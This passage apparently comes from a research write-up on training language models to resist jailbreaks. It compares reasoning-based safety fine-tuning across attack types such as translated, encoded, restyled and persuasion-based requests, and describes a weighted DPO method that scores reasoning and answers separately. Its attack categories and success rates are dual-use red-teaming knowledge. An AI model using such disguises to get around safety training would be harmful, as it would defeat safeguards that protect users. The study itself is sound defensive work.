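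Reasoning helped most against requests translated into other languages. A model trained on safety examples without reasoning was still vulnerable to half of these requests, and adding reasoning cut that share by more than four fifths. Even general examples with reasoning halved the rate. A model that writes out what a request means may be restating it in a form that its training covers. Encoding a request almost never worked as an attack, even before training, probably because the model couldn't read the encoded text, as with GPT-3.5 Turbo in the early jailbreak experiments.

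The gain was roughly two thirds for both unmodified requests and rewritten styles. Better refusal of harmful requests in general could explain that result, without any special ability to recognize disguised ones. For persuasion, the gain was only about a fifth. The table is evidence about unfamiliar attacks only to the extent that the training examples contained no similar disguises.

In about 15% of the remaining failures, sound reasoning preceded an unsafe answer, or faulty reasoning preceded a safe one. Ordinary DPO scores the whole text at once, so it can reward bad reasoning that comes before a good answer. Alignment-Weighted DPO calculates separate DPO losses for the reasoning and the final answer, then weights each in proportion to how much the paired texts differ in harmfulness on that part. If the harm scores differ by 1 for the reasoning and by 3 for the answer, the weights are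 0.25 and 0.75.

To make the pairs for this stage, the reasoning-trained model writes several answers to each prompt and a judge model scores them. The pairs start on-policy, but the method doesn't need to replace them as training continues. Hu and colleagues report that the weighting makes the model more robust to a range of jailbreaks. Even their comparison model, trained with ordinary DPO, had attack success rates of 5.8% on rewritten styles and 1.5% on persuasion, lower than any of the SFT versions.
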